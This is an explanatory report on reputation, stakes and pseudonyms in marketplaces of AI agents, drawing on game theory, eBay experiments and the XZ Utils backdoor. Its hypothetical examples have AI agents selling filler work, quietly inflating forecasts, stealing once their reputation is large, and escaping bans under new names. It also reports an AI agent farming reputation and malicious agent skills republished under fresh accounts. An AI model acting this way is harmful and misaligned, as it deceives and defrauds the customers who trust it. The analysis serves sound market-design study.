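In simulations where 40 per cent of peers were malicious and always supplied fake files, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake when peers chose their sources at random. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10 per cent, mostly files that honest peers had passed on by mistake. Malicious peers did more damage when they supplied some real files too. In another simulation, with 20 malicious peers and 53 honest ones, fakes reached 28 per cent of downloads when the malicious peers supplied real files half the time.

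EigenTrust assumes that peers who supply authentic files also rate other peers honestly. That is reasonable when strangers swap music, but less so in a market, where a supplier may do excellent work and still have a strong reason to rate a competitor unfairly.

### What buyers see and how they respond

Resnick and colleagues tested whether buyers pay more to sellers with a good reputation by working with an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. The dealer had a net score above 2,000, with a single negative rating, and he opened seven new accounts with no history. Over twelve weeks he sold matched pairs of postcard lots, randomly assigning one lot in each pair to his established account and the other to a new one. He kept the descriptions, prices and service as similar as he could.

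Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 per cent more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical lot. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to nearly 20 per cent, so the premium is quite uncertain. Some of it may also reflect personal experience, because 23 of the established seller's 137 bidders had bought from him and rated him before. Still, the design avoids a common problem in studies of ordinary sales, where experienced sellers also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster.

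In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and gave each account one or two negative ratings complaining that the goods were not as described. The dealer then sold 35 more matched pairs. Accounts with negative ratings sold 14 of their lots and the others sold 16, and what buyers were willing to pay did not differ significantly. This result is hard to reconcile with Dingledine and colleagues' view that even a few vocally unhappy customers ruin an eBay seller.

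The sample was small, but buyers seem to have ignored useful information. In a separate set of eBay sales by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7 per cent of sales led to a neutral or negative rating when the seller's record was clean, compared with 2.5 per cent when it had one earlier blemish. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score, which one blemish hardly changes. They cite a 2004 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying a percentage next to the score in 2003. A purchasing agent could read the whole record in seconds, but only if the platform makes it available and the agent checks it.

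Scores also become less informative when almost everyone has a high one. Sellers on eBay received negative ratings only 1 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in ratings came from laxer standards rather than better service. When ratings are this inflated, 4.5 stars may be close to the lowest score available, and a buyer who doesn't know this will take it for a recommendation.

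Buyers can also follow scores too closely. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers in a network where everyone downloaded from the source with the highest standing. One peer gained an early lead and was on course to supply almost all downloads of the files it had. When peers instead chose sources at random, with better-rated ones more likely to be picked, the same peer supplied only about 8 per cent of downloads. When everyone used the top-rated source, a different peer took the lead each time the simulation was run. If thousands of purchasing agents all hire the top-rated seller, that seller may likewise owe its position mostly to luck, and the others get little chance to show what they can do.

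### How many people need to know

A record that few people look up has little effect, however accurate it is. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how widely known it has to be. In their model, people meet in random pairs, and one of each pair can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. The same two people are unlikely to meet again, so a helper can expect a return only from others who know about the help. Such a return is called indirect reciprocity.

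Suppose most people help anyone except those they know to have refused help, and q is the chance of knowing a partner's record. Someone who helps pays c when it is their turn to give and receives b when it is their turn to receive, for a total of b − c. Someone who always refuses pays nothing and receives b only from people who don't know their record, which comes to (1 − q) × b on average. Helping is the better policy if b − c is larger than (1 − q) × b, which simplifies to

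q > c/b.

With b = 1 and c = 0.1, people must know more than one partner in ten by reputation. That alone isn't enough, because a record also needs time to have an effect. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same values of b and c, the minimum is about 1.2 rounds when everyone's record is known (q = 1) and three when one in five is known (q = 0.2).

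Roughly the same arithmetic applies to the forecasts. An honest operator receives $60 per job and spends $20 on computing. One known for selling filler spends nothing, but sells only to customers who have not checked its record. Honesty earns more if more than a third of customers check. Shopping agents that accept the first proposal they receive, as many did in the simulated marketplace, would lower that share.

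Word of mouth reaches a smaller share of people as a group grows. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each encounter. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. A public registry avoids this problem because anyone can consult it, however large the market.

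Records can also be wrong. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) analyses a population in which everyone sees the same records but a fraction μ of assessments are reversed. For simple rules of judgement, the paper's general condition reduces to (1 − 2μ) × b > c. Errors shrink the reward for good conduct because some people who help get a bad name and some who refuse get a good one. With the forecast figures, honesty is still the better choice as long as fewer than a third of assessments are wrong. Ratings can therefore be fairly unreliable and still do some good, provided people use them and errors do not systematically favour cheats.

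### Faults that ratings miss

Ratings are good at exposing frequent, obvious faults. If an agent returns filler half the time, several of its first ten customers will almost certainly be unhappy, and its score will soon settle near 0.5.

An agent that betrays one customer in a hundred is much harder to spot. It has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first hundred deals without a betrayal. If only half of its customers leave ratings, the chance that its record shows no betrayals after those deals rises to 61 per cent. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address a peer that slips a virus into every hundredth copy of a file.

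Even a complete record of such an agent can look reassuring, because a score that only counts good and bad outcomes leaves out how bad the worst ones are. With 99 good deals and one betrayal, the agent's beta score is 0.98. If a buyer gains $10 from a good deal and loses $100 in a betrayal, the agent is still worth hiring, with an average gain of $8.90 a deal. If a betrayal costs $2,000, the buyer loses an average of $10.10 a deal, but the score is still 0.98.

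Some harm never reaches the ratings because the victims don't notice it. If the data-analysis agent slightly inflates its forecasts for a drinks company's brands, each chain orders a little too much of them and attributes the surplus to the weather. Six thousand good ratings are then no more informative than six, because every customer has missed the same error. A registry might detect the pattern if it stored forecasts and actual sales instead of star ratings, because an analyst could compare the errors brand by brand across thousands of customers. But the chains would have to hand over their sales figures, which few would want their rivals to see.

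## When the loss of a reputation is enough to deter cheating

A bad rating deters an operator from cheating only if the future profit it would lose is greater than what it could gain by cheating. In the forecast example, the operator saves $20 by supplying filler on one job. If customers find out and leave, it loses its $40 profit on every later job. But if competition had pushed the price down from $60 to $20, honest forecasts would earn no profit, so the operator would lose nothing if customers left.

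Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain when the threat of losing future sales keeps sellers honest. They assume that no court enforces promises, that buyers cannot judge quality in advance, and that every buyer hears about a cheat by the next period. Even then, sellers always cheat if the price only covers their costs, so buyers refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality. Sellers stay honest only if the price is high enough that the present value of the profits they expect from future sales exceeds what they could gain by cheating once. The idea is old, and Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith's remark that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because of the precious metals in their care.

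Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be. If good work costs c, the worst work costs c₀, and r is the interest rate over the time it takes buyers to notice, then

price = c + r × (c − c₀).

If customers need a quarter to grade a forecast and interest is 2.5 per cent a quarter, a premium of 50 cents over the $20 cost is enough to deter cheating. The required premium rises steeply if the operator may soon go out of business. An operator with an even chance of still being in business next quarter values next quarter's profit at about half of today's, which is equivalent to r = 1 and requires a premium of $20. At the actual price of $60, honesty is more profitable than cheating as long as the operator thinks it has at least a one-in-three chance of still trading next quarter.

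This calculation assumes that a cheat sells no more than an honest seller. Klein and Leffler allow a cheat to expand, since poor work is cheap to produce. A higher price then benefits both honest sellers and cheats, and with interest at 5 per cent a period, it favours honesty only if the cheat's extra sales are less than 20 times the honest volume. Klein and Leffler considered this condition quite reasonable, and it is reasonable for a factory. But an agent that returns filler might serve a hundred times its usual number of customers before the first one complains, and raising the price would then reward cheating more than honesty.

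Klein and Leffler also assume, in a footnote, that a seller who has been caught cheating cannot start again in the same trade under a new name, and the rest of their theory depends heavily on this assumption.

### How long a cheat has to stay away

Suppose an agent earns 10 a period, and its operator values income one period from now at 0.9 times the same income today. This 0.9 is the discount factor, and it is lower for operators who are impatient or expect to close soon. The agent's reputation is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

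Now suppose the agent can steal a sum instead of doing this period's honest work. If nobody ever deals with it again, it gives up 100, so exclusion deters any theft up to that amount. If it can return to full business after n periods without income, it gives up only this period's 10 and the income from those n periods, which is worth

10 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ) = 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹).

With five empty periods, this comes to about 47. If the agent can return immediately and for free, it gives up only 10. An operator that plans to steal again after every return faces the same limits, because it makes the same comparison each time. The table shows the largest theft that exclusion deters at different discount factors.

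| Empty periods before return | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 19 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 68.6 | 86.2 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 89.1 | 131.9 |
| Never returns | 20 | 100 | 200 |

Five periods of exclusion are almost as bad as a permanent ban for an operator with a discount factor of 0.5. Longer exclusion mainly deters operators who plan to stay in business.

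All these figures are for customers who notice every theft. If they notice only one theft in ten, an agent that steals can expect to keep its reputation nine times out of ten, and even permanent exclusion deters only thefts of up to 19.

They also apply to everything the agent can take at once. If 20 customers each pay 10 in advance, the agent holds 200, twice what its reputation is worth, although each customer sees only its own small payment to a seller with a good record. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, warns that a buying agent that bases payments directly on a reputation score can risk any amount, because the score does not limit its losses.

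### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

In the example above, the agent's income never changes. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, income grows with the agent's reputation. More customers bring more fees, which the agent would lose by cheating, but they also entrust the agent with more money that it could steal.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
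| F | Reputation level, from 0 to 1 | varies |
| M | Maturity of the record, from 0 to 1 | varies |
| v(F, M) | Volume of business the agent handles | √(F × M) |
| θ | Share of that volume a cheat can take | 0.70 |
| f | Fee an honest agent earns, as a share of volume | 0.06 |
| R | Cost of getting back into business after cheating | 0.05 |
| s | Stake, as a share of volume | varies |
| a | Cost per period of tying up each unit of stake | varies |

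Each period the agent decides whether to be honest. An honest agent earns f × v, minus the cost of its stake and effort. Better work brings better ratings, which raise F. F updates like the weighted average described earlier, with weight λ on the latest rating. Maturity adjusts in the same gradual way to how much business the agent does. An agent that cheats takes θ × v, loses its stake, pays R and continues with a worse reputation.

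How much business an agent loses by cheating depends on whether it keeps its name. Suppose F and M are both 1 and λ is 0.1. If the agent cheats and keeps its name, one terrible rating lowers F to 0.9 and leaves M at 1, so it still has 95 per cent of its business. If it has to take a new name, F and M both restart at 0.01 in the simulations, and its business falls to 1 per cent of the maximum. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future business, cheating becomes more attractive the more of its reputation the agent keeps. When they solved the whole model numerically, cheating was generally the best choice for a smaller range of reputations if cheats had to take a new name.

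This may seem odd, because people usually worry that new names help cheats. In the simulations, though, the agent has to take a new name and loses all the reputation it has built up. A real operator could choose to keep the old name if customers were slow to react and drop it if they were quick, so it would face the milder of the two punishments.

The effect of a growing reputation is easiest to see when the reputation hardly changes in a single period. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no stake, each unit of business is worth 0.70 to a thief, once, and 0.06 a period to an honest agent, which adds up to 0.60 over time. Each extra unit therefore adds 0.10 to the advantage of theft. However, the thief pays 0.05 to re-enter the market and can expect to earn only about 0.005 under its new name. Theft is the better choice once 0.10 × v exceeds roughly 0.045, which happens when the agent has about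 45 per cent of the maximum business.

An agent with these incentives is honest while it is small and cheats once it is large enough. Its good record is accurate, but a customer who trusts it more as the record grows will be most confident just when the agent has most reason to steal. With a discount factor of 0.95, each unit of business is worth 1.20 to an honest agent and still only 0.70 to a thief. Growth then strengthens honesty, and the agent never cheats. In general, without a stake, temptation rises with reputation if

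θ × (1 − β) > f,

where β is the discount factor. Higher fees and more patient operators favour honesty, and larger sums within the agent's reach favour theft.

Gatta and colleagues tested how well this simple rule holds when reputations change faster. When they gave the latest period a weight of 0.001, the numerical solution almost matched the formula. As they raised the weight to 0.1 and 0.2, the difference grew, and a better reputation made theft more tempting for some agents and less tempting for others.

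None of these values come from a real market. The model also assumes that ratings always reflect conduct and that cheating always damages the agent's reputation, so it probably overstates how well reputation works. It still shows that a high score alone is not evidence that an agent would lose more than it would gain by cheating.

### What a stake adds and what it costs

A stake is money that an agent deposits and loses if it is found to have cheated. In this model, the agent deposits a share s of the volume it handles. Ignoring effort, which only makes honest work less profitable, cheating pays more than honesty in the current period if

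(θ − s) × v − R > f × v − a × s × v,

which simplifies to

[θ − f − s × (1 − a)] × v > R.

With the baseline values and no stake, this becomes 0.64 × v > 0.05. Any agent with more than about 8 per cent of the maximum business would therefore earn more this period by cheating, and only the value of its future business can deter it.

A large enough stake removes the temptation altogether. The agent with the most to steal has v = 1, so it gains nothing this period by cheating if

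s ≥ (θ − f − R) / (1 − a).

If tying up money costs 3 per cent a period, the agent must deposit at least 0.59/0.97, or about 61 per cent, of the money it handles. An honest agent would then spend about 30 per cent of its fees on maintaining the deposit.

A much smaller stake is enough if the operator cares about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and reputations that hardly change, the paper's formulas imply that a stake of about 8 per cent keeps even the largest agent honest, at a cost of 4 per cent of its fees. But an operator who plans to disappear tomorrow cares about neither future business nor the cost of returning, so deterring them takes a stake of about 66 per cent (0.64/0.97). A marketplace that doesn't know an operator's plans must therefore either impose a heavy cost on honest agents or accept that some short-lived agents will steal.

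Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that always stay honest, a larger stake never increases the effort they put into their work and may reduce it. A better reputation attracts more business, but more business requires a larger stake, which reduces the reward for improving. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake would reduce the burden on agents. Effort also tends to rise as an agent's record matures and to fall as its reputation improves, because further improvement then brings in less additional business.

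A larger stake can even make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business, if the cost of tying up money (a) is greater than 1 − β. In the simple version of the model, this does not turn honest agents into cheats as long as each unit of stake costs less than the fee on a unit of business. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the agent's fees, in which case honest agents would lose money by staying in the market.

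The model also assumes that someone can decide when an agent deserves to lose its deposit. That may be simple if the agent disappears with a payment, but it is much harder if a forecast merely turns out to be wrong.

### Two years of good work before a backdoor

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of the Linux operating system, relied on it. A single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after the program for years. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement.

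More improvements followed. In 2022 people writing under other names began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied that it was an unpaid hobby project and that he had long-term mental health problems, and suggested that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) concludes that the complainers were probably fake, because many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the program directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

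The release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run any command on affected systems without logging in. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins were using too much computing power and traced the problem to XZ Utils. He disclosed the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), before the affected version had reached most users.

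Jia Tan's record until then was good. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's history and found that only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were to translations and documentation, which took little effort and attracted little scrutiny. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered questions and announced new releases. Przymus and Durieux found no evidence that anyone had used the backdoor, and they doubt that anyone could easily have distinguished Jia Tan from an enthusiastic volunteer.

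The theory explains why Jia Tan's long record offered no protection. Maintaining XZ Utils was unpaid, so Jia Tan had no future income to lose (f was close to zero), and the access that came with the role was potentially worth a great deal (a large θ × v). GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended the account, but that could hardly matter to someone who had built up the name in order to use it once.

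Where honest work is badly paid, limiting what a trusted party can do alone may help more. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring two out of three independent parties to approve each release of such a program. Jia Tan's approval would then not have been enough. The paper presents this as a design option and did not test it on a reconstruction of the attack. The second approver would also have to check carefully. Collin worked alongside Jia Tan during the final months, and the project's history lists him as the committer of a change in which a subtle typo disabled a security feature. The timeline suggests that he probably missed the typo.

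Building trust in order to betray it used to take people a lot of patient work, but Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce that work. An AI agent called Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and within two weeks had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Several projects accepted its work, and the agent then emailed maintainers to ask for paid jobs, citing the accepted changes as evidence of its skill. TechNadu calls this reputation farming but reports no betrayal, and an honest newcomer looking for work might do the same.

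A record's age is harder to fake than its length, because software can complete a hundred jobs in two weeks but cannot make an account older than it is. Age is still weak protection against an operator willing to wait, who could run many agents at once for little more than the cost of running one.

### How long a record should last

A long memory for good conduct can protect a cheat, because an agent with many good deals on record can afford an occasional betrayal. Shapiro extended the price formula to cover buyers who change their minds slowly. If they give the latest result a weight w, the premium becomes

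(r / w) × (c − c₀).

With w = 0.2, the premium is five times as large as when buyers judge a seller only by its latest job. For the operator with an even chance of closing within a quarter, it rises from $20 to $100. The grocery chain would then have to pay $120 for a forecast to keep the operator honest, which is more than the forecast is worth to the chain.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies what happens to reputations in the very long run. In its example, a seller meets a new customer each period. The seller decides whether to work carefully, and the customer decides whether to trust the seller. Careless work always earns the seller 1 more than careful work, and being trusted always earns it 2 more than not being trusted. A seller that is always careful and always trusted makes 2 a period, while one that is always careless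 and never trusted makes 1.

Customers see only an imperfect sign of how careful the seller was. Suppose careful work looks good 90 per cent of the time and careless work 30 per cent. If customers know that the seller only wants to make as much money as possible, the seller cannot average more than about 1.83 a period in any equilibrium, because customers must sometimes punish it for bad luck. It can earn that much even if customers remember only the last job. With a discount factor of 0.9, they can trust the seller whenever that job looked good, and only about 7 per cent of the time when it looked bad. The seller then has just enough reason to be careful, but it does careful work only half the time.

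Customers may instead believe that some sellers are careful by nature. An ordinary seller can then profit by imitating them. Cripps and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a patient ordinary seller can expect to average close to 2 a period, counted from the start, but they prove that this advantage cannot last. Once customers are nearly convinced that the seller is careful by nature, one bad result hardly changes their minds, so a small lapse barely harms the seller's reputation. The seller lapses now and then, the bad results accumulate, and customers eventually work out that the seller is ordinary.

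The result depends on customers seeing conduct imperfectly. If they saw it perfectly, the first lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could keep it careful indefinitely. The result also describes only the long run, so many years of good service could come first. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing customers' uncertainty about the seller. For instance, a seller's character might change from time to time, so that customers always have a reason to look at its recent conduct. Operators who keep replacing their agents' models may unintentionally give customers that reason.

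These results favour letting good ratings lose weight as they age, but forgetting evidence of theft shortens the punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9, five periods of exclusion are enough to deter an agent that can steal no more than 40, while an agent that can steal 80 must be excluded for 15 periods. A registry could therefore let routine ratings fade within months and keep findings of serious fraud for years, keeping them longer if the agent could have stolen more.

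Keeping such findings forever would make sense if they were always right. But suppose an honest agent has a 2 per cent chance each period of being wrongly found to have cheated. If exclusion is permanent, about 64 per cent of honest agents will have been excluded after 50 periods. If exclusion lasts five periods, an honest agent spends only about 9 per cent of its time excluded. In the earlier example, the shorter exclusion raises the value of an honest agent's business from about 85 to 93, but lowers the largest theft that exclusion deters from about 85 to 44.

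Mistakes of this kind happen. When the XZ backdoor was discovered, GitHub suspended both Jia Tan's account and Collin's, and restored Collin's five days later. Collin had deceived nobody, and a permanent ban would have removed the person best placed to repair the program. Przymus and Durieux report that he then had to go through almost three years of changes to find the malicious ones.

Forgiveness also gives an operator a reason to keep its name after a mistake, because it can expect to recover. An operator that is permanently banned has a strong reason to take a new name, and the ban then hurts it only until the new name attracts business. If that takes three periods, the largest theft a ban can deter is about 34, even if the registry never deletes a record.

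## Starting again under a new name

A ban applies to a name, and an operator can get a new one. In the forecast example, the data-analysis agent sells filler to the grocery chain for $60. Three months later the chain discovers this and leaves a bad rating. By then the operator is running the same software under a new name and offering forecasts to the pharmacies. They look up the new name and find nothing against it, because it has no ratings yet. By the time they complain, the operator has a third name. The ratings are all accurate, but future customers won't see them because they are attached to names the operator no longer uses.

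People were starting again under new names online before AI agents existed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts a press report about a woman who joined an internet support group claiming to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard of claiming to be dying of AIDS. eBay tried to stop members from escaping their feedback by carrying it over to any new username, but they could register again with a different email address.

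### A market where names are free

Friedman and Resnick studied how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

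| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 each | Player −1, partner 2 |
| **Player cheats** | Player 2, partner −1 | 0 each |

At the end of each period, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

If names were permanent, a mild punishment would be enough to deter cheating. Players would cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous period. A cheater would gain 1 and then lose 2 in the next period, so it would end up worse off unless it was likely to leave first. When players can freely change names, a cheater returns as a newcomer, everyone cooperates with it, and it can cheat again.

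In theory, the players could still trust newcomers if they all cooperated until somebody cheated, then punished everyone by never cooperating again. This threat would deter a rational cheat, but a lost connection can look like cheating, and a few malicious players may enjoy wrecking things. Friedman and Resnick therefore add to their model a small chance that a player does the opposite of what it intended, and a single error then ends all cooperation. Making the punishment temporary doesn't help in a large market. If one action in a thousand goes wrong, 10,000 players will get through a period without an error about once in 22,000 periods, so the punishment would hardly ever stop.

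### Paying your dues

The alternative is to treat every newcomer badly for a while. Under the rule Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", a newcomer cooperates with an established player, who cheats it. Established players cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. A player that breaks the rule can expect everyone to cheat it, so its best option is to take a new name and go through the newcomer period again.

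Suppose 10 per cent of players leave each period. An established player who cheats another gains 1, and has a 90 per cent chance of still being there next period, now as a newcomer. If it then meets an established player, it gets −1 instead of 1. If it meets another newcomer, it gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have taken as an established player. Its average loss is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71, which is more than it gained. Players therefore need to collect dues in only some periods, which a public random signal can select. In a large population with few mistakes, the share of periods is

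1 / [(1 − α) × (2 − α)],

or about 58 per cent in this example. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the two receive 1 between them instead of 2. Averaged over all players and periods, the loss is

α / (2 − α),

or 5.3 per cent of what full cooperation would produce. Newcomers bear all of it.

| Average payoff per period (10% turnover) | Permanent names | Free names |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, in its first period | 1.00 | −0.05 |
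| Established player | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| All players | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A newcomer loses about 1.05 in its first period and then earns back 0.06 a period from later newcomers. It needs another 18 periods to break even, and only about 15 per cent of players stay that long. Players who stay longer than that do better than they would if names were permanent.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does substantially better if the population is large, mistakes are rare and fewer than 30 per cent of players leave each period. In a large population, someone is always making a mistake, so one more act of cheating barely changes how everyone else behaves. A cheat can therefore lose only the better treatment that an established name receives over a new one, and this advantage has to outweigh the gain from cheating. Cheating newcomers creates the advantage with the least loss, because the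 established player gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2, a net loss of only 1. Restricting newcomers to small deals is less efficient, because it sacrifices trade without giving anything to established players.

Mistakes do little damage when names are permanent. At a 1 per cent error rate, players lose at most 2 per cent of what full cooperation would produce. When players can change names freely, the same errors rule out any scheme that trusts newcomers, and an honest player who makes a mistake has to accept a newcomer's worse treatment again.

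Outside the model, newcomers' dues are usually milder. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, like the new accounts in the postcard experiment. When people trade cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation posts a card first and hopes that the other will do the same. A new data-analysis agent could offer a discount. An operator saves $20 on each filler forecast, so if it has an 80 per cent chance of still trading next quarter, a new name must cost it at least $25 a forecast in that quarter to deter filler. Newcomers would then have to charge at most $35, while established agents charge $60.

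### Entry fees and one name per person

Charging for each new name would make the dues explicit. If the market's operator shared the fees equally among existing players, no money would be lost, and someone who kept one name for an average time would get the fee back. But people who expected to leave early would lose money, and others might stay only to collect the payments. Friedman and Resnick also consider giving the fees to charity or letting the operator keep them, which solves both problems but means that honest players never get their fees back.

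It is also hard to set a fee that suits both rich and poor players. In the paper's example, 10 per cent of players leave each period, so full cooperation is worth 10 to a player over an average lifetime. Poor players mind a fee of 1 as much as losing 1 in the game, while wealthy players mind it a hundredth as much. The poor will therefore pay at most 10 to join, but it takes a fee of about 111 to stop the wealthy from cheating and buying another name. Any fee that deters the wealthy keeps out the poor. A marketplace that charged every agent the same fee would have this problem with hobbyists and large companies.

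Some sites make registration slow instead of charging for it. Friedman and Resnick call this wasteful because nobody benefits from the time applicants lose. Slow registration is also a weak barrier to software that can fill in forms.

Their preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given setting, such as an auction site. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and refuses second requests. Players can still use ordinary names, but others refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Choosing the special identifier therefore commits a player to not coming back under another name, so other players can trust newcomers who have one.

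The intermediary does not need to know which name belongs to whom. In Friedman and Resnick's illustration, the applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the applicant takes out and shows to others. A cryptographic method called a blind signature does the same with numbers. The intermediary could still guess whose name it was if it appeared right after someone applied, so applicants should wait a random time before using their new names.

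The system fails if people can borrow or buy other people's real identities. It also needs a single issuer, or several that share their records, because otherwise an applicant could get one identifier from each. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in an earlier version of the paper, suggest auctioning the right to be the only issuer and auditing the winner. They also point out that someone has to decide how large a setting should be. One identifier for the whole internet would let people everywhere see a cheat's bad record, but it would also let members of an education forum read what someone had posted in a political one.

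For AI agents, the limit on identities would have to apply to operators, because an operator can create any number of agents. A permanent identifier also makes a false accusation more serious, because an honest operator could not start again under a new name.

### Cheap names in evolving populations

Friedman and Resnick assume that players work out what is best for them, whereas evolutionary models assume that whatever strategy earns most becomes more common. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang study tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a stranger and then copies the partner's last move. When names are permanent and players are likely enough to meet again, no other strategy can invade a population that plays tit-for-tat.

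A cheat that changes its name after every round is always a stranger, so tit-for-tat always cooperates with it. Suppose players get 3 each for cooperating and 5 for cheating a cooperator, and there is a 90 per cent chance of another round. Two tit-for-tat players then earn an average of 30 each over the whole game, while the cheat earns 50. Tit-for-tat resists such cheats only if a new name costs more than

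(T − R) / w,

where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and w is the chance of another round. In this example that is about 2.2. If both players get 1 when both cheat, a cheat no longer gains by changing its name once a new one costs more than 4.

Feldman and Chuang also tried a more cautious version that cooperates with strangers only some of the time. When anyone can change names freely, cheaters still do better than agents using this version, however rarely it cooperates with strangers. If it never cooperates with strangers, cooperation never starts.

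Shared records give better results. Feldman and Chuang extended Nowak and Sigmund's model of indirect reciprocity by adding cheats who constantly change names. Players who consult records can drive these cheats out, but only if they help strangers less than half the time. (The exact threshold depends on how many players start with a good record.) Once the cheats have gone, the average payoff is proportional to how often players help strangers, so players who help 40 per cent of the time get only 40 per cent of what full trust would produce. This loss is much larger than in Friedman and Resnick's model because players here get a bad record for refusing to help a stranger, whereas Friedman and Resnick's players stay in good standing when they cheat a newcomer as the rule requires. A registry would therefore do well to distinguish an agent that cheats a customer from one that declines to deal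 with an unknown name.

*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) tests a rule that allows for differences in how badly strangers behave. In the simulated file-sharing network, some peers took files, gave nothing back and changed names after every transaction. Cooperation collapsed when the other peers always helped strangers. When they never helped strangers, cooperation survived if peers shared their records but failed if each peer knew only its own dealings.

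Under the adaptive rule, peers track how much strangers have recently given and taken. If strangers have supplied four files and taken ten, a peer has a 40 per cent chance of helping the next one. With shared records, this worked as well as never helping strangers, as long as fewer than about a tenth of the peers were replaced after every transaction. It also worked with private records. The rule needs no fee or central authority, but it makes an honest newcomer's treatment depend on how other newcomers behave. In a market flooded with malicious agents, honest new agents would get almost no business.

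Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) found in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* that penalising all newcomers seriously reduces performance only when turnover is high. Friedman and Resnick's formula similarly gives a loss of 0.5 per cent when 1 per cent of players leave each period, and 14 per cent when a quarter do. If operators create a new agent for each job and delete it afterwards, most names in a market will be new even if everyone is honest.

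### When software creates the names

In 2001, a person could change names with a few keystrokes but still had to register the new name and start again. Software can register names in bulk in advance and move an agent to the next one as soon as a bad rating appears. The operator loses no time, and the agent is just as capable under its new name.

Attackers already use new identities to keep distributing malicious software tools. Koi Security (2025) tracked an attacker it calls TigerJack, who published at least 11 malicious extensions for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, under three publisher names. The extensions could steal source code, mine cryptocurrency or give the attacker control of the computer. Two of them infected more than 17,000 developers before Microsoft removed them. According to CyberMaterial's summary of Koi's findings, the attacker then republished the same code through new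 accounts. The two original extensions remained available in OpenVSX, a separate registry used by the AI coding tools Cursor and Windsurf.

Something similar happened on ClawHub, a registry of "skills" that people add to their OpenClaw agents. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counted 386 malicious skills from seven accounts, several of which ClawHub later deleted. One account published 354 of them, including 28 copies of an "auto-updater" under slightly different names. Its skills had almost 7,000 downloads. At the time, publishers needed only a GitHub account at least a week old, according to a news report reposted by RedGem.

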